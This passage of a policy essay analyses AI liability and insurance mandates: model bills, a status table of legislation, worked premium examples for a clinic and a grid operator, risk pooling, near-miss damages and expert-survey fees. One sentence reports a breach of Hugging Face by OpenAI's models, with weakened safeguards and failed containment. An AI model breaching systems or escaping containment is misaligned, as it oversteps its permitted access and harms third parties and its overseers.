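The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, has drafted two model bills on AI liability. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would let victims of a defective model sue any developer, distributor or deployer that helped cause the harm. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would exempt deployers but make developers liable, regardless of fault, for disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure.

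An Illinois bill would instead protect frontier developers from civil liability at almost the same threshold, when someone uses their models to kill or seriously injure 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). An insurance mandate would have no effect on protected developers in such disasters, because they would have no liability to insure.

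The table gives the last known status of the main legislation. None of it would require insurance.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Licensed verifiers assess the largest developers | Sent to committee, July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Product liability claims against developers and deployers | Introduced September 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Voluntary verification that counts as evidence in court | Law; pilot begins July 2027 |
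| Ohio House Bill 628 | Verified companies gain a strong defence against lawsuits | In committee, August 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Certified developers gain a shield from liability | Failed in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Frontier developers gain a shield for catastrophes | In committee, spring 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Victims can prove their case more easily | Withdrawn in 2025 |

The dates for the two federal bills come from LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

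Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to require insurance. States may find it easier to start with deployers, because the bill would override some state rules for developers, including new auditing and incident-reporting requirements. A state that wanted a mandate might then impose it on the companies it could regulate with the least risk of being overridden, even if other companies were better able to prevent the harm.

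### How the designs meet the conditions

The table applies the main conditions from economic theory to each design.

| Design | Care observable? | Losses frequent enough? | Firm keeps a stake? | Insurer can pay? | Firm can prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate on deployers | Equipment and logs, yes; staff attention, rarely | For robots and cars; not yet for most generative AI | Only with a meaningful deductible | Yes, unless one model fails everywhere | Misuse, yes; faults in the model, no |
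| Weil's mandate on developers | Partly, through tests | For smaller losses | Only if the law requires it | Within the insurable layer | Mostly |
| Trout's catastrophe cover | Partly, through specialist inspections | No | Yes, especially if developers own the insurer | Doubtful above $500 million without a new insurer | Mostly |
| Trout's government fee | As far as experts can judge | No | Yes, if the fee reflects care | Yes, short of an existential disaster | Mostly |
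| Licensed verifiers | Partly, through audits | Not required | Yes, up to the firm's assets | No insurer | Mostly, if they check developers |
| Liability alone | By a court, after the harm | Not required | Yes, up to the firm's assets | No insurer | Depends on whom the law makes liable |

The incident database would help with the first two conditions under any of these designs. It would help less with catastrophes, because even complete records would contain few or none.

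### What a small deployer can control

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* cites economic research finding that AI developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the businesses that use their models. Users can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer knows more about it than they do. That is a reason to put a mandate on developers, though deployers can still prevent some harm.

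A clinic, for example, can decide which tasks to give an AI model. It can test the model on old cases first, require a nurse to approve every dose, record mistakes and stop using the model if they become too common. An insurer could check some of these precautions and lower the clinic's premium for taking them. But the clinic can't retrain the model, inspect its training data or stop the developer from changing it overnight.

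Suppose a $1 million improvement to the model would save each of 1,000 clinics $10,000 a year in expected harm. Together the clinics would save $10 million a year, but no single clinic would pay $1 million to save $10,000. An insurer that covered 300 of them would save $3 million a year, so it would have a reason to press the developer for the improvement or refuse to cover clinics that used the older version. A mandate on deployers might influence developers in this way if a few insurers had many customers, but the influence would be much weaker if dozens of insurers each covered a handful of clinics.

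Making developers repay deployers' insurers would be more direct. Under OpenAI's standard terms, a clinic that owed a patient $2 million might recover only the $20,000 it had paid OpenAI that year. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, if a court found the model defective and the developer 70 percent responsible, the clinic or its insurer could seek $1.4 million from the developer. The patient could still collect the full $2 million from the clinic first, so a clinic without that much money would still need insurance, which the bill doesn't require.

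A legislature could combine the two ideas, as Britain did for self-driving cars, by making the deployer's insurer pay the victim and then recover the developer's share. This would give both the deployer and the developer a reason to prevent the harm within their control, at least where claims were large enough to be worth pursuing.

A mandate on developers has a different weakness. Weil's proposal would require cover only up to what private insurers can pay, and the richest developers could often pay that much themselves, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows. Requiring such a company to carry $2 billion of cover would add little to what victims could collect, and could weaken the company's incentive to be careful if the insurer charged a flat premium.

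*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* offers another reason to require rich developers to buy insurance. The companies that most underestimate the danger may be the most willing to develop AI quickly, and so the most likely to finish first. A premium would make them pay now for a distant cost they might otherwise ignore. This is plausible, but the evidence from employers and drivers doesn't test it, because neither group was deciding how quickly to develop a dangerous technology.

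The companies that most need insurance to pay their victims often can't fix the model. A mandate works best when the same company needs the insurance and can fix the model, such as a small firm that builds and runs its own delivery robots. A small developer that releases a powerful model for anyone to download might be another example.

### The catastrophe that the premium leaves out

Suppose a company uses AI agents to manage equipment on electricity networks. It expects to cause $1 million a year in small losses, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a blackout that does $10 billion of damage. The blackout's expected cost is $10 million a year, ten times the expected cost of the small losses.

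The law requires the company to carry $25 million of cover. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay, the premium is:

$1,000,000 + (0.001 × $25,000,000) = $1,025,000

Only $25,000 of the premium is for a catastrophic blackout, or a quarter of one percent of its expected annual cost. If the company has $20 million of its own assets, it also stands to lose an average of $20,000 a year from a blackout. Other people bear the remaining $9,955,000 of the expected annual cost.

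Weil replies that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses also tend to prevent catastrophes, so a premium based mainly on small losses could still make catastrophes rarer. Let a be the fraction by which a precaution reduces small losses and b the fraction by which it reduces the chance of a blackout. The company and society save:

company: $1,000,000a + $45,000b

society: $1,000,000a + $10,000,000b

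The $45,000 is the $25,000 in the premium plus the $20,000 the company expects to lose from its own assets. The table applies these formulas to each of four precautions separately, on the assumption that the insurer can see all of them and price them correctly.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Small losses | Chance of blackout | Company saves | Society saves | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
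| Basic monitoring | $300,000 | Down 40% | Down 40% | $418,000 | $4.4 million | Yes |
| Constant expert monitoring | $600,000 | Down 50% | Down 50% | $522,500 | $5.5 million | No |
| Separate backup controls | $500,000 | No change | Down 50% | $22,500 | $5 million | No |
| Automatic updates everywhere | $100,000 | Down 30% | Up 50% | $277,500 | Loses $4.7 million | Yes |

Weil's reply works for basic monitoring, which the company buys to reduce small losses, and other people get nearly all of the $4 million benefit from fewer blackouts. But reducing small losses justifies only limited spending, not constant expert monitoring, even though that monitoring is worth far more than it costs.

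The backup controls prevent only the catastrophe, so the company has almost no reason to install them. The automatic updates are worse because they fix everyday faults quickly but let one bad update disable every site at once. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows that this danger is realistic.

A company with $1 billion of its own assets instead of $20 million would make better decisions because it would have more to lose, not because of the $25 million policy. It would save about $512,500 by halving the chance of a blackout, so it would install the backup controls. It would also reject the automatic updates.

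In support of his reply, Weil cites the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, pointing out that the same weakened safeguards and failed containment could contribute to a much worse disaster. The breach is a good example of overlap, but most of the precautions involved were the developer's to take. Of the measures Weil lists, a deployer can monitor its agents and restrict what they can reach, but it can do little to prevent the theft of a model from the developer.

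Nobody has measured how often AI precautions reduce both kinds of loss. The incident database that CSIS recommends could help if it recorded near misses and the safeguards in place. Until researchers have such data, Weil's reply is a reason to expect some reduction in catastrophes, but it doesn't justify leaving them to insurers.

### Making someone pay for the rest

Raising the compulsory limit would make the premium cover more of a catastrophe's expected cost. The premium for a $2 billion policy would include $2 million a year for the blackout, a fifth of its expected cost. The premium for a $10 billion policy would include all of it, but insuring that one company would take up half of the roughly $20 billion that Trout thinks the whole commercial market could cover.

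Deductibles can't solve this problem. If the network company had to pay the first $5 million of any loss, it would have more reason to prevent small accidents. But a $10 billion blackout would bankrupt it whatever the deductible, so its incentive to prevent one would hardly change.

Weil suggests that all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a disaster it can't fully pay for, as American reactor owners do. Suppose there are five developers, each with $20 billion, and one has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If it alone is liable, it can lose only $20 billion, so halving the risk saves it an average of $10 million a year. If all five share the cost equally, it still saves $10 million, but the other four together save another $40 million. This gives the other four a strong reason to check its work, and victims can collect in full.

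Sharing smaller losses would weaken a developer's incentive to reduce risk. If the same developer might cause $10 billion of harm and had to pay for it alone, halving the risk would save it $5 million a year. If the others paid four-fifths, halving the risk would save it only $1 million. Shared payments should therefore begin only after the responsible company has paid as much as it can.

The arrangement also depends on rivals being willing to inspect one another. Reactor owners in different regions rarely compete for customers, whereas AI developers guard their methods. A $100 billion disaster would bankrupt all five developers in the example, so Congress would probably limit what each could owe, which would also weaken the incentive. Sharing liability would work even less well among 10,000 small deployers, because none could supervise the rest and many could not pay.

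Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose the network company has a 1 in 50 chance each year of an accident that nearly causes the blackout. If a court ordered it to pay $500 million each time, it would pay an average of $10 million a year, even if the blackout never happened. That equals the expected annual cost of the blackout.

This helps when companies can't pay for catastrophes. The network company can lose only its $20 million, but a near miss is 20 times as likely as the blackout, so its expected damages would be up to $400,000 a year instead of $20,000. That is still far below $10 million, but it gives the company a much stronger reason to be careful.

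The right amount is hard to choose. If near misses happened every ten years instead of every 50, the right award would be $100 million instead of $500 million. Trout objects that courts would have to guess, that they might struggle to identify which accidents were near misses, and that using punitive damages in this way would be new and might be unconstitutional. Trout adds that the uncertain threat of these awards could lead developers to spend more on lawyers than on safety.

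Large awards would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, which would undermine a confidential incident database. Congress could bar the use of the reports in lawsuits, but victims and courts would then find it harder to learn about the near misses that were supposed to lead to damages.

Trout proposes instead that developers pay before anything goes wrong. If a training run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the government would charge $10 million. It would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would reward answers that were more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if respondents expect most others to be honest. The government could also exclude a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

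The fee would charge the whole expected cost to the company that can change the model, without needing an insurer that could pay for the disaster. But honest experts can still be wrong, and there would be too few disasters to correct their estimates. The survey would also have to cover each developer's precautions. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on the answer would reward a developer for training a smaller model, but not for testing it better. Trout makes a similar criticism of the old nuclear fees, which depended only on a reactor's maximum power.

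A fee on training would also not make deployers more careful. The network company's agents might be safe in an office but dangerous when connected to a power grid, so the regulator would need separate rules for use on the grid.

### When no insurer will sell

A mandate becomes a ban if nobody offers the required cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might sell frontier developers catastrophe policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Trout expects that no insurer would sell developers a policy with a limit much above $500 million.

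At those prices, $300 million of catastrophe cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The insurer would expect to pay out only $300,000 a year on the network company's policy. The premium would make sense only if the company had at least a 1 in 17 chance each year of a loss that used up the whole policy. Underwriters in an earlier survey added at most 77 percent when they priced uncertain earthquake risks. The much higher prices for AI suggest that insurers either fear much more frequent disasters or don't want the business.

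Suppose the network company's service is worth $15 million a year before accident costs of $11 million. Society gains from the service, but a coverage limit high enough to raise the premium to $18 million would force it to close. If the service were worth only $5 million, it should close, but a limit as low as $25 million would let it continue because the premium would be only $1,025,000.

Weil accepts premiums that force a company to slow down. Trout would oppose a halt caused only by a shortage of insurance, and suggests two ways to avoid one. Developers could form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, or the government could require existing insurers to offer cover through a joint pool.

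A mutual would have access to the developers' engineers and would return any surplus to its members. But if five developers each paid it $40 million a year, it would take ten years to collect enough for a single $2 billion claim. It would need starting capital, reinsurance, or the right to demand more money from its members after a disaster.

Either insurer would probably have no competitors, so it could keep the benefits of its safety research. But Trout warns that a monopoly insurer may have less reason to raise standards under a negligence rule. Courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does, so if every developer has the same weak safeguard, the insurer may owe less than if one developer improves it. Trout therefore prefers liability regardless of fault.

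A joint pool could also sell to small deployers that ordinary insurers refused. But if it charged them all the same premium, it would repeat the mistake of the public funds that charged the same for old and new fuel tanks. To avoid this, it would have to offer discounts for precautions it could verify and refuse companies that were clearly dangerous.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises excluding failures at the company supplying the model, and legislators would also have to decide whether a compulsory policy could do this. If it could, a clinic might meet its mandate and still have no cover when its model failed, but if the law forbade the exclusion, insurers might refuse to cover clinics at all. A developer or government fund that paid for failures affecting many clinics would let insurers cover each clinic's own mistakes, such as ignoring a warning or using the model for a task it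 was unfit for.
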